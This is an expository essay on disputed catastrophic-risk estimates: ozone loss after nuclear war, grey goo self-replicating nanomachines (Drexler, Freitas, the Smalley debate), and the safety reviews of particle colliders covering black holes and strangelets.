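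Estimates of ozone loss from the same war have risen. Soot heats the stratosphere, which speeds up reactions that destroy ozone. This loss would add to that caused by chlorofluorocarbons, a family of industrial chemicals. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (Xu, Xia and colleagues, 2026) traces the estimates of global loss for 5 Tg of soot: 20% to 25% in the 2014 simulation, about 25% in a 2021 one, and about 40% in a 2025 one. The latest figure is higher because the 2025 simulation added reactions on the surface of smoke particles, as well as chlorine and bromine from burning city materials.

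From the 2021 and 2025 simulations, Xu and colleagues estimate 5,300 to 9,800 additional skin cancer deaths within 10 to 15 years, and up to 75,000 over the following century. They assume that people would spend as much time outdoors as before. A war between the United States and Russia that released 150 Tg would reduce skin cancer deaths, by about 8,500 within 15 years and by up to about 17,000 over the following century, because thick smoke would block ultraviolet light in the first years. Skin cancer deaths can therefore fall as a war gets worse, but Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they would be a small part of the toll in either case.

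All these revisions depend on soot reaching the upper atmosphere. If the fires sent up only a tenth of the assumed 5 Tg, the ozone loss would be much smaller too. More precise estimates of the effects of 5 Tg do not show whether that much soot would reach the upper atmosphere.

### Charges of political motive

Both sides have given their opponents reasons for suspicion. Sagan described nuclear winter in *Parade*, a Sunday newspaper magazine, almost two months before the TTAPS paper appeared in *Science*, and soon afterward argued in *Foreign Affairs* for deep cuts in nuclear arsenals. Robock told Eos that the wildfire study should help to warn the world that nuclear weapons "can never be used", and he credits the research of the 1980s with helping to end the arms race. Critics can fairly ask whether scientists with such aims question frightening results as readily as reassuring ones.

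The US Defense Department had the opposite interest. In a 1985 report to Congress, it agreed that nuclear war must be prevented but rejected the suggestion that fear of a nuclear winter could partly replace other means of deterring the Soviet Union. It also accused the Soviets of repeating American analysis back to the United States and using it for propaganda. Andreev, by contrast, credits Soviet and American scientists with developing the hypothesis independently. Los Alamos and Livermore design nuclear weapons, so advocates of disarmament can question their motives too. Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophes, has funded some of the more recent research by Robock and Toon's side.

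Researchers' motives predict their results less well than one might expect. Livermore has the same institutional interests as Los Alamos, yet its scientists found that intense fires could change the climate. Schneider, who helped lower the first estimates, was already well known for warning about global warming and had no obvious wish to make nuclear war seem safer. Knowing a researcher's motive also does not identify an error in the work. The criticism that Reisner's group used too little fuel would be just as strong if the group had worked at a university, and the criticism that Mills assumed the height of the smoke does not depend on his views about disarmament.

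Politics probably has more influence on which assumptions researchers find natural. Nobody knows how much fuel an average target would contain, so a group can in good faith choose a dense city center or a suburb, and that choice largely determines the result. Scouras and colleagues think mixing science with politics also contributed to governments' loss of interest, though they give more weight to the end of the Cold War. As interest faded, much of the research that might have narrowed the range of reasonable assumptions faded too.

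## Grey goo: runaway self-copying machines

*Grey goo* is a nickname for a mass of microscopic machines that copy themselves without limit, using living things as raw material, until little of the living world remains. Nobody has built such a machine, so people have had to argue about designs on paper, whereas researchers who study nuclear winter can at least examine real fires.

The American engineer K. Eric Drexler introduced the idea of grey goo in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. Most of the book is about the *molecular assembler*, a device that would build objects by bringing reactive molecules together in exactly the right positions. Drexler expected assemblers to make almost anything, precisely and without pollution. They could therefore also make more assemblers, and he warned that such machines might spread like blowing pollen and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of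 days".

Drexler did not say how likely grey goo was. In *You have been 'grey gooed'* (2004), he explained that he had sketched a worst case because he feared the public would find the benefits so appealing that they would ignore the dangers.

### Drexler's doubling calculation

Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, reprint the calculation from Drexler's book. He estimated that a robot arm and its housing would need about a million atoms. With more arms, a simple computer and a reader for the tape that held its instructions, the machine would still have fewer than 150 million. He assumed a billion to leave a margin for error. Since a fast enzyme can process almost a million molecules a second, he supposed that the machine could place a million atoms a second. The time to make one copy is then

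1,000,000,000 atoms ÷ 1,000,000 atoms per second = 1,000 seconds,

or about 17 minutes, which is close to the time a bacterium takes under good conditions.

A machine that copied itself every 1,000 seconds would make 36 copies in ten hours. If each copy also made copies at that rate, the population would double every 1,000 seconds and reach 2³⁶, or more than 68 billion, in the same time. Drexler wrote that the machines would weigh a ton in less than a day.

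If the doubling continued, the machines would weigh as much as all the carbon in living things about 11 hours after that, and would outweigh the Earth 9 hours later. Outweighing the Earth is impossible, so something would have to stop the doubling before then. The important question is whether it would stop before the machines had done enormous damage.

Drexler's imaginary machine floated in a bottle of chemicals that supplied its parts and energy. Outside the bottle, it would have to find food, break down wood and leaves, get rid of waste heat and travel to new places. Freitas and Merkle add that endless doubling assumes machines that never wear out. But even if every machine broke after making just two copies, the number of working machines would still grow by about 60% every 1,000 seconds.

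### Alarm after 2000

The scenario reached a much wider audience in April 2000, when *Wired* magazine published *Why the future doesn't need us* by Bill Joy, the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. Joy (2000) named nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of atoms and molecules), robotics and genetic engineering as threats to human survival. He traced his unease to meeting the inventor Ray Kurzweil at a conference in the autumn of 1998.

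Dixon (2000), in *Manifest Technology*, called the essay a "controversial cover story". It had force partly because readers did not expect such a warning from a leading technologist. A commentary on the website Edge described the debate as extraordinary because the technology was so far off that it would be premature to say it was even in its "infancy".

Michael Crichton's 2002 novel *Prey*, about a swarm of nanomachines, spread the fear further. In 2004 a scientist complained in *Physics World* that a new scare story about nanotechnology seemed to appear almost every week. Public concern had grown because more people had heard of the scenario. There was little new evidence that it was likely, and nobody had come any closer to building a machine that could copy itself in the wild.

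### Freitas's limits on "global ecophagy"

Robert Freitas, a research scientist at the nanotechnology company Zyvex in Texas, soon responded to the debate with calculations. In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (2000), he asked how quickly self-copying machines could consume the living world, a process he called *global ecophagy*, and whether anyone would notice in time.

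**Raw materials.** Freitas put the mass of all living things at about 5 × 10¹⁵ kilograms, of which 23% is carbon. Machines built mainly of carbon could therefore reach a total of about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ kilograms. Ordinary rock contains plenty of other building materials but very little usable energy, whereas living things would supply both carbon and fuel. Some elements would be scarce. Drexler's published machine designs used so much sulfur that collecting it could slow copying by a factor of up to 41.

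Freitas thought the smallest machine that could digest every kind of living matter would have about 70 million atoms and copy itself in about 100 seconds. One such machine and its copies would use up the carbon in living things after about 110 doublings, or three hours.

Self-copying machines drifting at 10 meters per second, roughly the average wind speed, would need about a month to cover the Earth from one starting point. They would need six hours from 10,000 evenly spaced points and 40 minutes from a million. A laboratory accident happens in one place, so a catastrophe lasting only a few hours would require someone to distribute the machines around the world first.

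**Waste heat.** The most important limit in Freitas's analysis is that building things gives off heat. He assumed that the machines would release about 100 megajoules (MJ) for each kilogram they built, roughly five times the heat from burning a kilogram of wood. The Earth loses heat by radiating it into space, and it radiates faster when it is hotter. For any given surface temperature, Freitas could therefore calculate the shortest time in which the machines could complete their last doubling without making the Earth hotter than that:

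time in seconds = heat released ÷ (2.8 × 10⁷ × *T*⁴ − 1.75 × 10¹⁷).

Here *T* is the temperature in kelvins, the first term in the brackets is the heat the Earth radiates, and the second is the heat it receives from the Sun, both in watts. At 100 MJ per kilogram of living matter, the heat released is 5 × 10²³ joules. The last column of the table shows the results for machines a thousand times more efficient.

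| Average surface temperature | Last doubling at 100 MJ/kg | Last doubling at 0.1 MJ/kg |
|---|---|---|
| 12 °C (4 °C of warming in Freitas's model) | About 20 months | About 14 hours |
| 27 °C | About 4 months | About 3 hours |
| 100 °C (water boils) | About 12 days | About 17 minutes |

At 100 MJ per kilogram, the machines could thus be fast or hard to detect, but not both. If they copied themselves every 100 seconds until the Earth's surface reached 27 °C, and travel did not slow them, a single machine could become 50 million metric tons of machines in under three hours. They would then equal only 0.001% of the mass of living things, but heat would prevent them from continuing at the same speed, and the last 17 doublings would take about seven months. Satellites could detect the warmth long before the last doubling.

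Machines that spread slowly enough to avoid being detected by their heat would need many years to consume the world's living matter. People could still find them by sampling soil, water and air. Plants would also grow back, and Freitas estimated that the machines would have to consume between 0.4% and 10% of the world's living matter each year to outpace this regrowth.

Freitas's 20-month figure is rough because it counts 100 MJ for every kilogram of living matter, although the carbon supply would limit the machines to less than a quarter of that mass. Counting only the machines built in the last doubling gives a little over two months. The earlier doublings would add some time, but the warning would still be much shorter than 20 months.

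The assumption about efficiency matters even more. Drexler had suggested that machines might in theory release only 0.1 MJ per kilogram, in which case waste heat would give almost no warning. Freitas knew of no design that could do this, and pointed out that living things, after eons of evolution, use about 38 MJ for each kilogram of carbon they take from the air.

Freitas also considered "gray dust", hypothetical machines that would float in the air and live on sunlight and carbon dioxide. If people noticed the dust only when it had dimmed the Sun by 1%, they would have about three and a half hours before it blocked the Sun completely. Sensitive dust monitors might give an earlier warning. To clear the sky, Freitas proposed that defensive nanorobots, which were also hypothetical, carry fine nets down through the atmosphere from a million sites.

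Freitas concluded that vigilant authorities could detect every scenario he had examined early enough to respond. He wanted satellites to watch for unexplained hot spots, a research program on defenses, and an immediate international moratorium on building machines that could forage and copy themselves. He also made an engineering judgment, independent of his calculations about heat, that such machines were "highly unlikely to arise solely by accident" because they would be so hard to design.

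Freitas gave the first detailed reasons to think a global catastrophe would be slower than Drexler's "matter of days", but his reassurance depended on people keeping watch and having a defense ready. In *Freitas on Gray Goo*, the computer scientist Finney (2000) thanked Freitas for bringing numbers to a debate full of generalities, though he had "a number of concerns". According to Freitas and Merkle, Joy objected later that year to relying on a defensive "nanoshield".

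### The Drexler–Smalley debate

Richard Smalley, a Rice University chemist who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon, thought no defense against grey goo was necessary. He wrote in *Scientific American* in September 2001 that "self-replicating, mechanical nanobots are simply not possible in our world."

He gave two reasons. A chemical reaction involves several atoms at once, so he argued that an assembler would need several tiny fingers to control them. Fingers made of atoms would be too big to fit into the space where the reaction happens (the "fat fingers" problem). An atom might also bond to the finger holding it, so that the finger could not release it in the right place (the "sticky fingers" problem).

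Drexler replied in an open letter in 2003, and *Chemical & Engineering News* printed it that December with three further letters between the two men. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduced the exchange. Drexler wrote that he had never proposed such fingers. The atoms in a molecule already hold one another in place, so an assembler would only have to bring two molecules together in the right position. Enzymes do precise chemistry without fingers, and so do ribosomes, the structures in cells that build proteins.

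Smalley accepted that something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry, but he pointed out that known enzymes work in water. Life can make wood and bone this way, but not steel or a silicon crystal. He asked Drexler what kind of chemistry could be as precise without water.

Drexler answered that his proposed factories would contain "no enzymes, no living cells, no swarms of roaming, replicating nanobots". Conveyors and mechanical arms would move molecules in a dry environment and prevent most unwanted reactions by keeping the molecules apart until they were meant to react. He called this method *mechanosynthesis*. He asked for an independent scientific review.

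Smalley wrote that pushing two molecules together would usually produce the wrong reaction, and that he had seen no convincing argument that more than a very short list of reactions would work reliably.

Smalley's original objection was weak because it concerned a design that Drexler had not proposed, but his later one was stronger. Drexler could cite calculations and general principles, but not a machine that had built anything complicated in this way. He and his supporters could reply that nobody had proved it impossible. In June 2004, according to the Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology*, he said no scientist had been willing to endorse Smalley's claim that controlled chemical synthesis requires water. A piece in the magazine *The New Atlantis* (2004) likewise took the view that nobody had sustained a scientific case against him.

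In 2006, reviewers for the US National Academies took neither side, saying that nobody could reliably predict what such manufacturing systems would eventually be able to do. They favored funding researchers who could produce experimental demonstrations. The encyclopedia entry *K. Eric Drexler* quotes their review.

The debate was also less relevant to grey goo than it seemed. Freitas and Merkle point out that Smalley's two original objections were to mechanosynthesis, not self-copying. Self-copying is possible, since bacteria do it. If Smalley was right, his argument ruled out dry mechanical replicators but not replicators that use the wet chemistry of life, such as mirror bacteria.

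Both men also had practical reasons to care about public opinion. Smalley had spent a decade promoting a national nanotechnology research program and believed frightening speculation endangered support for it. He described reading 30 school essays on the subject, nearly half of which assumed self-copying nanobots were possible, and told Drexler, "You and people around you have scared our children." Drexler believed claims of impossibility were holding back American research on a technology with great military importance.

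### Factories instead of free-living machines

In June 2004 the Institute of Physics announced a new article by Drexler under the headline "Nanotechnology Pioneer Slays Grey Goo Myths". He had written "Safe Exponential Manufacturing" with Chris Phoenix, another nanotechnology researcher, for the institute's journal *Nanotechnology*. They argued that molecular manufacturing did not need machines that could live and copy themselves independently.

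"Safe Exponential Manufacturing", a 2004 paper by Chris Phoenix and Eric Drexler, proposed a factory small enough to sit on a desk. Each of its microscopic parts would do one job, and none could copy itself. The factory as a whole could still make the parts for a second factory, so the number of factories could grow exponentially. Freitas cites an earlier estimate by Drexler that a manufacturing system of this kind could produce its own mass in about 1,000 seconds, the same time as in the 1986 calculation. But the factory would depend on people to supply prepared chemicals, power and instructions. Drexler compared its mobility to that of a desktop printer.

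A free-living replicator would be harder to build than such a factory and less efficient, because it would have to carry equipment for finding food, digesting it and surviving outdoors. Drexler therefore thought nobody would have an incentive to build one, and he called grey goo "an obsolete distraction".

Engineers who did want small replicators could make them depend on people. Freitas and Merkle describe machines that would receive instructions broadcast from outside, and others that would need an artificial "vitamin" to copy themselves. The vitamin requirement resembles the biological containment of the 1970s. Such safeguards work well against accidents, but someone who wanted a dangerous machine would leave them out.

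Phoenix and Drexler did not rule out runaway machines. Drexler wrote that physical law does not forbid them, and that the main danger was what people might choose to do with powerful technology amid economic and military competition. He judged an accident much less likely than his 1986 warning had suggested, but a machine built deliberately would have equally bad consequences. He did not regret raising the subject, but wished he had given it a less catchy name.

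Drexler's reasons for wanting to end the discussion went beyond engineering. He thought fear of grey goo had hampered research and led other scientists to deny that his ideas could work. By his account, though, researchers had begun to abandon small self-copying systems more than ten years before 2004, well before Joy's essay, so he did not invent the factory argument that year to calm the public.

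### The British report and the Oxford survey

On July 29, 2004, Britain's Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering published *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies*, a report the government had requested the year before. Its working group had seen no evidence that anyone would develop self-copying mechanical nanomachines in the foreseeable future. The group considered other questions more urgent, particularly how tiny manufactured particles might affect health and the environment. Its judgment about self-copying machines was mainly about timing and did not rule out their arrival within a century.

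In July 2008 the philosopher Nick Bostrom organized a conference in Oxford on global catastrophic risks, where participants made some of the few risk estimates for this case. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reports their best guesses about what would happen before 2100, and the table gives the median answers.

| Cause | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
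|---|---|---|---|
| Nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| The worst nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |

The participants ranked nanotechnology weapons and AI as tied for the most likely cause of extinction, and put the chance of extinction from a nanotechnology accident ten times lower. This agrees with Drexler's view that misuse was the greater danger. However, neither category is the same as grey goo, because a weapon need not copy itself and an accident need not involve runaway machines.

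The numbers are also weak evidence of the true risk. Sandberg and Bostrom called the survey informal, warned that several biases had probably affected it, and did not report how many people answered. They excluded blank responses, although some people may have left a blank to mean zero. People who attend a conference on global catastrophes are also likely to worry about them more than other experts do. Nobody had asked a similar group the same questions in 2000, so the survey cannot show whether concern had fallen.

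People who study global catastrophes now discuss nanotechnology much less than AI or engineered pandemics. When they do, they tend to worry that precise manufacturing would make dangerous weapons easier to produce. The philosopher Toby Ord gave separate estimates of the risk from AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change in his 2020 book *The Precipice*, but none for nanotechnology.

### Why concern fell

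Nobody refuted the grey goo scenario. Freitas's equations allow a fast catastrophe if the machines release very little heat, and Smalley never showed that all self-copying machines were impossible. But Freitas gave good reasons to doubt that one escaped machine could destroy the biosphere within days, so the fastest version of the accident is less plausible than it was in 1986.

The change of design better explains why specialists stopped worrying about accidents. Once they had a simpler way to make things, a runaway accident could happen only if someone first built a complicated machine with no commercial use. Recombinant DNA researchers had also settled on a safer design than the one first feared, but they were using it every day, whereas Drexler's factory existed only on paper. The change also does not explain why public concern peaked years after researchers had started to abandon the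 old design.

The wider loss of interest is probably due more to the technology's failure to arrive. In 2013 the publicity for Drexler's book *Radical Abundance*, on the Oxford Martin School's *K. Eric Drexler* page, still described atomically precise manufacturing as coming "soon". As of 2026, nobody has built a general-purpose assembler or a desktop nanofactory. Each year without one is a reason to lower the estimated chance of a catastrophe by 2100, but it is little evidence of what people would do with the technology if they had it. If someone built a working nanofactory, the delay would no longer be reassuring, though the argument that accidents are unlikely would still apply.

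## Particle colliders and black holes

Nobody has built Drexler's self-copying machine, but physicists did build the particle colliders that alarmed people after 1999, and they had to decide whether to switch them on. A collider accelerates two beams of particles to almost the speed of light, then crashes them together so that detectors can record what comes out. The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York, collided gold nuclei. The Large Hadron Collider (LHC), at the European laboratory CERN near Geneva, mostly collides protons.

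One collision releases little energy by everyday standards. The LHC's designers planned for 14 trillion electron volts (TeV), which Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, compare to the energy of two colliding mosquitoes. But the collider concentrates that energy in a space smaller than an atomic nucleus. People feared three results:

- **A growing black hole.** A microscopic black hole might settle inside the Earth and swallow it from within.
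- **A strangelet.** Ordinary nuclei are made of up and down quarks. A strangelet would also contain many of the heavier strange quarks. If such matter were more stable than ordinary matter, a strangelet with a negative charge could attract nuclei and absorb them until it had converted the whole planet.
- **Vacuum decay.** Empty space may not be in its lowest-energy state. A violent enough collision might then create a bubble of the lower state, which would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached.

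Physicists who reviewed these dangers kept concluding that the colliders were safe. Their reasons changed several times, especially for black holes.

### From "a pipe dream" to one per second

In 1999, as Brookhaven prepared to start RHIC, Walter Wagner wrote to *Scientific American* that by his calculations the collider had too little energy to make a black hole, but that he might be wrong (*Accelerator Disaster Scenarios, the Unabomber, and Scientific Risks*, 2008). The physicist Frank Wilczek replied that black holes at RHIC were not credible. He mentioned strangelets as a "speculative but quite respectable possibility", but thought a disaster from them implausible too. In *The Black Hole Case* (2009), an article on how courts should handle requests to stop such experiments, Eric Johnson notes the irony that a physicist seems to have started the strangelet scare while trying to calm fears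 about black holes.

Brookhaven's director asked four physicists, including Wilczek, to review the dangers. To measure how close RHIC would come to making a black hole, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* (1999), used the ratio

2*GM* ÷ *Rc*²,

where *M* is the mass of the colliding matter, *R* is the size of the region that holds it, *G* sets the strength of gravity and *c* is the speed of light. A black hole forms when the ratio reaches 1. They reported a value of 10⁻²². A second measure, for the quantum effects of gravity, came to 10⁻³⁴, and they called values anywhere near 1 "a pipe dream" for the foreseeable future.

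The first number is too high by a factor of roughly 40 billion. Their inputs, 10,000 billion electron volts of mass-energy in a region of 10⁻¹⁵ centimeters, give a ratio of about 3 × 10⁻³³. The error overstated the strength of gravity, and therefore the danger, but did not affect their conclusion.

A more serious weakness was the assumption that gravity follows the inverse-square law at distances far too small for anyone to have measured it. In 1998 Nima Arkani-Hamed, Savas Dimopoulos and Gia Dvali had proposed that space has extra dimensions, which gravity can enter but other forces cannot. Peskin (2008), in *The end of the world at the Large Hadron Collider?*, explains that gravity weakens with the square of the distance in ordinary space, but with *n* extra dimensions it would follow 1/*r*²⁺ⁿ at short range. With two extra dimensions, halving the distance would make gravity 16 times stronger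 instead of four. Gravity could then be strong enough at the LHC's energies to make black holes.

In 2001, two teams, Steven Giddings and Scott Thomas, and Savas Dimopoulos and Greg Landsberg, calculated that a particle collider could produce black holes if space has extra dimensions. Some predicted rates reached one black hole per second. The physicists were excited because these black holes would be evidence of extra dimensions and a chance to study quantum gravity in a laboratory.

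*Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) attributes the reversal to later advances in string theory, but the 1998 proposal had already been published when the Brookhaven reviewers wrote. The reviewers were wrong about the next collider, but their verdict on RHIC itself probably still held. RHIC collided quarks and gluons, the constituents of protons and neutrons, at about 0.2 TeV, and by 2008 experiments had ruled out strong gravity below roughly 1 TeV.

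### The reliance on Hawking radiation

After 2001, the main reassurance was that a microscopic black hole would vanish at once. Stephen Hawking had calculated in the 1970s that black holes emit radiation and lose mass, and that smaller ones are hotter. A black hole made at the LHC should evaporate in about 10⁻²⁶ seconds. A safety panel reported to CERN in 2003 that there was no basis for any conceivable threat from the LHC.

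Nobody has observed Hawking radiation, because the black holes astronomers know of are too large and cold. Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, acknowledge that Hawking's original derivation used assumptions that are apparently invalid, but physicists have since reached the same result in several other ways. A more general argument is that if two quarks can combine to make a black hole, quantum mechanics implies that the black hole can turn back into ordinary particles unless a conservation law forbids it, and no known law does.

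These are strong theoretical reasons, but Dimopoulos and Landsberg had suggested using collider black holes to *test* Hawking's theory. Critics reasonably asked whether the safety of the test should depend on the theory being right.

4gravitons' *LHC Black Hole Reassurance* (2024), a physics blog post, describes how a simple argument that even a stable black hole would be too small to absorb much matter can fail. The argument assumes that the hole absorbs only what falls directly into it, in which case it would not double in size before the stars burned out. The blogger learned from a friend that, with extra dimensions, the hole's gravity can capture matter from well outside its edge. In some versions of this scenario, it could consume the Earth in thousands of years.

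### What cosmic rays can and cannot show

Cosmic rays are fast particles from space, and some have far more energy than any collider can produce. When one with 10¹⁷ electron volts hits a proton at rest, the collision is equivalent to one at the LHC. Ellis and colleagues estimate that more than 3 × 10²² cosmic rays with at least this energy have struck the Earth. Each of the LHC's two largest detectors was expected to record about 10¹⁷ collisions in all, so cosmic rays have already repeated the LHC's program about 100,000 times on Earth and about a billion times on the Sun, which is a bigger target.

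This natural-analogue argument has a gap, because the products of collider and cosmic-ray collisions move at different speeds. At the LHC, two protons meet head-on with equal energy, so a black hole could be left almost at rest. A cosmic ray hits a stationary target, and whatever it makes keeps moving forward. A 14 TeV black hole made this way would have at least 100,000 TeV of energy and would cross the Earth at nearly the speed of light.

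Whether a black hole stopped inside the Earth or Sun would depend on its electric charge. Electrical forces slow charged particles in a well-understood way, and Giddings and Mangano calculate that the Earth would stop charged black holes of up to about 7 TeV. The Sun would stop much heavier ones. Since quarks are charged, most newly made black holes would be charged too, and the survival of the Earth and Sun is good evidence that charged black holes are harmless.

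A neutral black hole would interact with matter only through gravity. Peskin calls such holes "slippery" because they would be about a thousandth the size of a nucleus and would rarely hit anything. Stopping one would take about 3 million kilometers of rock, more than 200 times the Earth's diameter. Cosmic rays could therefore have been making neutral black holes in the atmosphere for billions of years without the Earth stopping any of them. The LHC would also make mostly fast ones, but a few might move slowly enough for the Earth's gravity to hold them.

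It is hard to see how black holes could be both stable and neutral, because they would lose their charge through quantum effects much like those behind Hawking radiation. Giddings and Mangano examined this case even though they knew of no consistent theory in which black holes lose their charge but do not emit Hawking radiation.

### The white-dwarf argument

A white dwarf is the burned-out core of a star, with roughly the mass of the Sun packed into a ball the size of the Earth. Giddings and Mangano argue that it is dense enough to stop even black holes that pass easily through most matter.

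1. **Growth inside the Earth.** They assume the fastest possible growth. The result depends mainly on the distance at which gravity stops feeling the extra dimensions and returns to its ordinary, weaker form. If this crossover distance is below about 20 nanometers, a trapped black hole would need longer than the Sun has left.
2. **Production on white dwarfs.** Cosmic rays would make the same black holes there. Heavy nuclei make fewer of them, because their energy is divided among many protons and neutrons. Even if every cosmic ray were an iron nucleus, a white dwarf would collect more than 5,000 black holes in 10 million years.
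3. **Stopping.** With six dimensions of space and time, the heaviest black hole the LHC could make would have to pass through 6.5 billion metric tons of matter per square centimeter before it stopped. A white dwarf with the Sun's mass has about 13 billion along its diameter.
4. **Growth inside the star.** Here they assume the slowest plausible growth. In the doubtful cases, a white dwarf would still disappear about 19,000 times faster than the Earth.
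5. **Observation.** Astronomers know of white dwarfs that are old enough, heavy enough and only weakly magnetic. (A strong magnetic field would rob cosmic rays of energy before they landed.) Giddings and Mangano list eight, with ages from about 100 million to 2.5 billion years.

If dangerous black holes existed, they would have destroyed these white dwarfs. The stars' survival rules out any crossover distance above about 1.5 nanometers, and the Earth is safe for any distance below 20 nanometers. These ranges overlap, so no dangerous value remains.

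| Dimensions of space and time | Shortest time to consume the Earth | Longest time to consume a dense star |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Tens of thousands of years | A few thousand years (white dwarf) |
| 7 | 6 to 80 billion years, depending on mass | 80 million years (white dwarf) |
| 8 or more | About 100 billion years | About 10 million years (neutron star) |

If there are eight or more dimensions, white dwarfs might not stop the heaviest black holes, so Giddings and Mangano also consider neutron stars, which are denser. This evidence is weaker because it depends on the composition of the most energetic cosmic rays, but it is also less necessary, because in those cases a black hole would take longer than the Sun's lifetime to consume the Earth.

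The argument is strong because its assumptions are pessimistic in both cases, with the black hole growing quickly in the Earth and slowly in the star. It also uses gravity and fluid flow at distances where physicists understand them well, so it doesn't depend on a theory of what happens inside the black hole.

Ellis and colleagues, whom CERN had asked to update the 2003 review, concluded that black holes presented "no conceivable danger". This was not independent confirmation, because their treatment of stable black holes relies on Giddings and Mangano's analysis, and Michelangelo Mangano, who worked at CERN, was an author of both documents. Peskin noted, more lightly, that his well-informed colleagues were planning sabbaticals in Geneva and that none were moving to Melbourne. Their plans suggest that they were sincere, although moving to Melbourne would not have made them much safer.

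### Plaga's objection

The physicist Rainer Plaga wrote the most detailed reply, *On the potential catastrophic risk from metastable quantum-black holes* (2008). He accepted Giddings and Mangano's technical results but questioned their starting assumptions. They had considered black holes that evaporate immediately and black holes that never radiate. Plaga proposed a third type, which radiates weakly when small and more strongly as it grows.

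In his example, a black hole trapped in the Earth grows to about a kilogram within a few milliseconds. By then its radiation is strong enough to push away incoming matter and hold its mass steady. It gives off 5 × 10¹⁶ watts, equivalent to a 12-megaton bomb exploding every second and about a third of the power the Earth receives from the Sun. The black hole would overheat the planet rather than swallow it.

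The same object inside a white dwarf would increase the star's heat output by only about one ten-thousandth, so astronomers would not notice it. Plaga had thus found a flaw in the general idea that anything able to ruin the Earth must also visibly destroy a dense star.

In *Comments on claimed risk from metastable black holes* (2008), Giddings and Mangano replied that Plaga's calculation contradicted his own premise. He had assumed that the black hole would radiate less than Hawking's theory predicts, but the power he calculated was more than 10¹⁹ times the predicted amount. He had used the formula for an ordinary black hole of 190,000 kilograms, which would be far smaller and hotter than the one in his scenario. A black hole's temperature falls as its radius grows, so a larger one radiates less. The one in Plaga's scenario has a radius of 10⁻⁷ meters, and Hawking's theory predicts that it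 would emit less than a thousandth of a watt.

This answer refutes the example, though Plaga did not accept it and added an appendix disputing it. His second objection does not depend on radiation. Giddings and Mangano considered only black holes at least three times as heavy as the energy at which quantum gravity becomes strong, because nobody can reliably calculate how lighter ones behave. Plaga suggested that lighter ones might also pass through white dwarfs.

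That gap is real, but a disaster would require two properties that are hard to reconcile. The black hole would have to interact with matter too weakly to stop in a white dwarf, yet strongly enough to consume the Earth once it had slowed down. Nobody can exclude this combination without a theory of quantum gravity, but Plaga offered no mechanism for it.

### Strangelets and the 120 deaths

The strangelet dispute was more about how small a risk must be to be acceptable than about the physics. Jaffe and colleagues listed four conditions for a disaster at RHIC and considered each unlikely. Strange matter would have to be stable in bulk, small lumps of it, called strangelets, would have to last long enough to do harm, the collider would have to be able to make them, and they would have to be negatively charged. Collisions at RHIC are extremely hot, while strangelets would be cold and dense, so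 making one has been compared to producing an ice cube in a furnace.

They also looked for evidence in nature. Iron nuclei in cosmic rays have been hitting iron on the Moon for billions of years without turning it into strange matter. From this they calculated an upper limit on the chance of disaster during RHIC's planned ten years, which ranged from 2 × 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁵ depending on their assumptions. When they considered only gold nuclei at RHIC's full energy, the Moon gave no useful limit.

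Strangelets made by cosmic rays hitting the Moon would move fast, as black holes would, and might break up before they stopped. Dar, De Rujula and Heinz, in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?* (1999), avoided this problem by considering cosmic rays that collide with each other in space, which can leave slow strangelets behind. Gas clouds would sweep these up as they formed stars, and the strangelets would then destroy the stars in explosions resembling supernovas. The researchers used the number of supernovas astronomers see to derive a bound of 2 × 10⁻⁸ on the risk for the ten years, which they called "safe and stringent". The bound fails if strangelets last long enough to do damage at RHIC but decay before a star can form.

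Kent multiplied the bound by the world's population, then about 6 billion:

2 × 10⁻⁸ × 6 × 10⁹ = 120 expected deaths.

Kent doubted that anyone would have authorized RHIC if it had been certain to kill 120 people. The most pessimistic lunar bound, a 10⁻⁵ probability of catastrophe, allows up to 60,000 expected deaths. Both figures come from upper bounds, so the true risk may still be zero. Kent argued that a bound is reassuring by itself only if people would accept a risk that high.

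Both groups had also misread their own numbers. Dar and colleagues wrote that it would be safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. Their upper bound on the risk was 2 × 10⁻⁸ per ten-year run, so over the 50 million runs in that period, the expected number of times the Earth is destroyed could be as high as one. The first version of the Brookhaven review said that bounds as weak as about 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error".

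Kent later guessed how this had happened. The Moon's survival is overwhelming evidence against a near-certain disaster at RHIC, which can be mistaken for overwhelming evidence of safety. If disaster were nearly certain, cosmic rays would have made at least 10,000 dangerous strangelets on the Moon, and the Moon's chance of surviving would be effectively zero (*e*⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰). But if the chance of disaster were 1 in 10,000, the expected number of strangelets would be only one, and the Moon would have a 37% chance of surviving (*e*⁻¹), so its survival is only weak evidence against a risk of that size.

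After Kent's criticism, the Brookhaven reviewers withdrew the claim that their bounds alone were reassuring enough. In their revised paper, they declined to say what risk would be acceptable and relied on theoretical arguments instead. Kent thought the revision was scientifically adequate but objected that the government had approved RHIC partly on the basis of the first version. Brookhaven's website was still directing readers to that version in April 2003.

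He also tried to work out what bound on the risk would be acceptable. British rules for nuclear waste set the limit at roughly a one-in-a-million annual risk of killing about five people. A catastrophe that killed 6 billion people would cause the same number of expected deaths if its annual risk were about 10⁻¹⁵. If future generations count equally and humanity could last another billion years at its present size, the limit falls to about 10⁻²².

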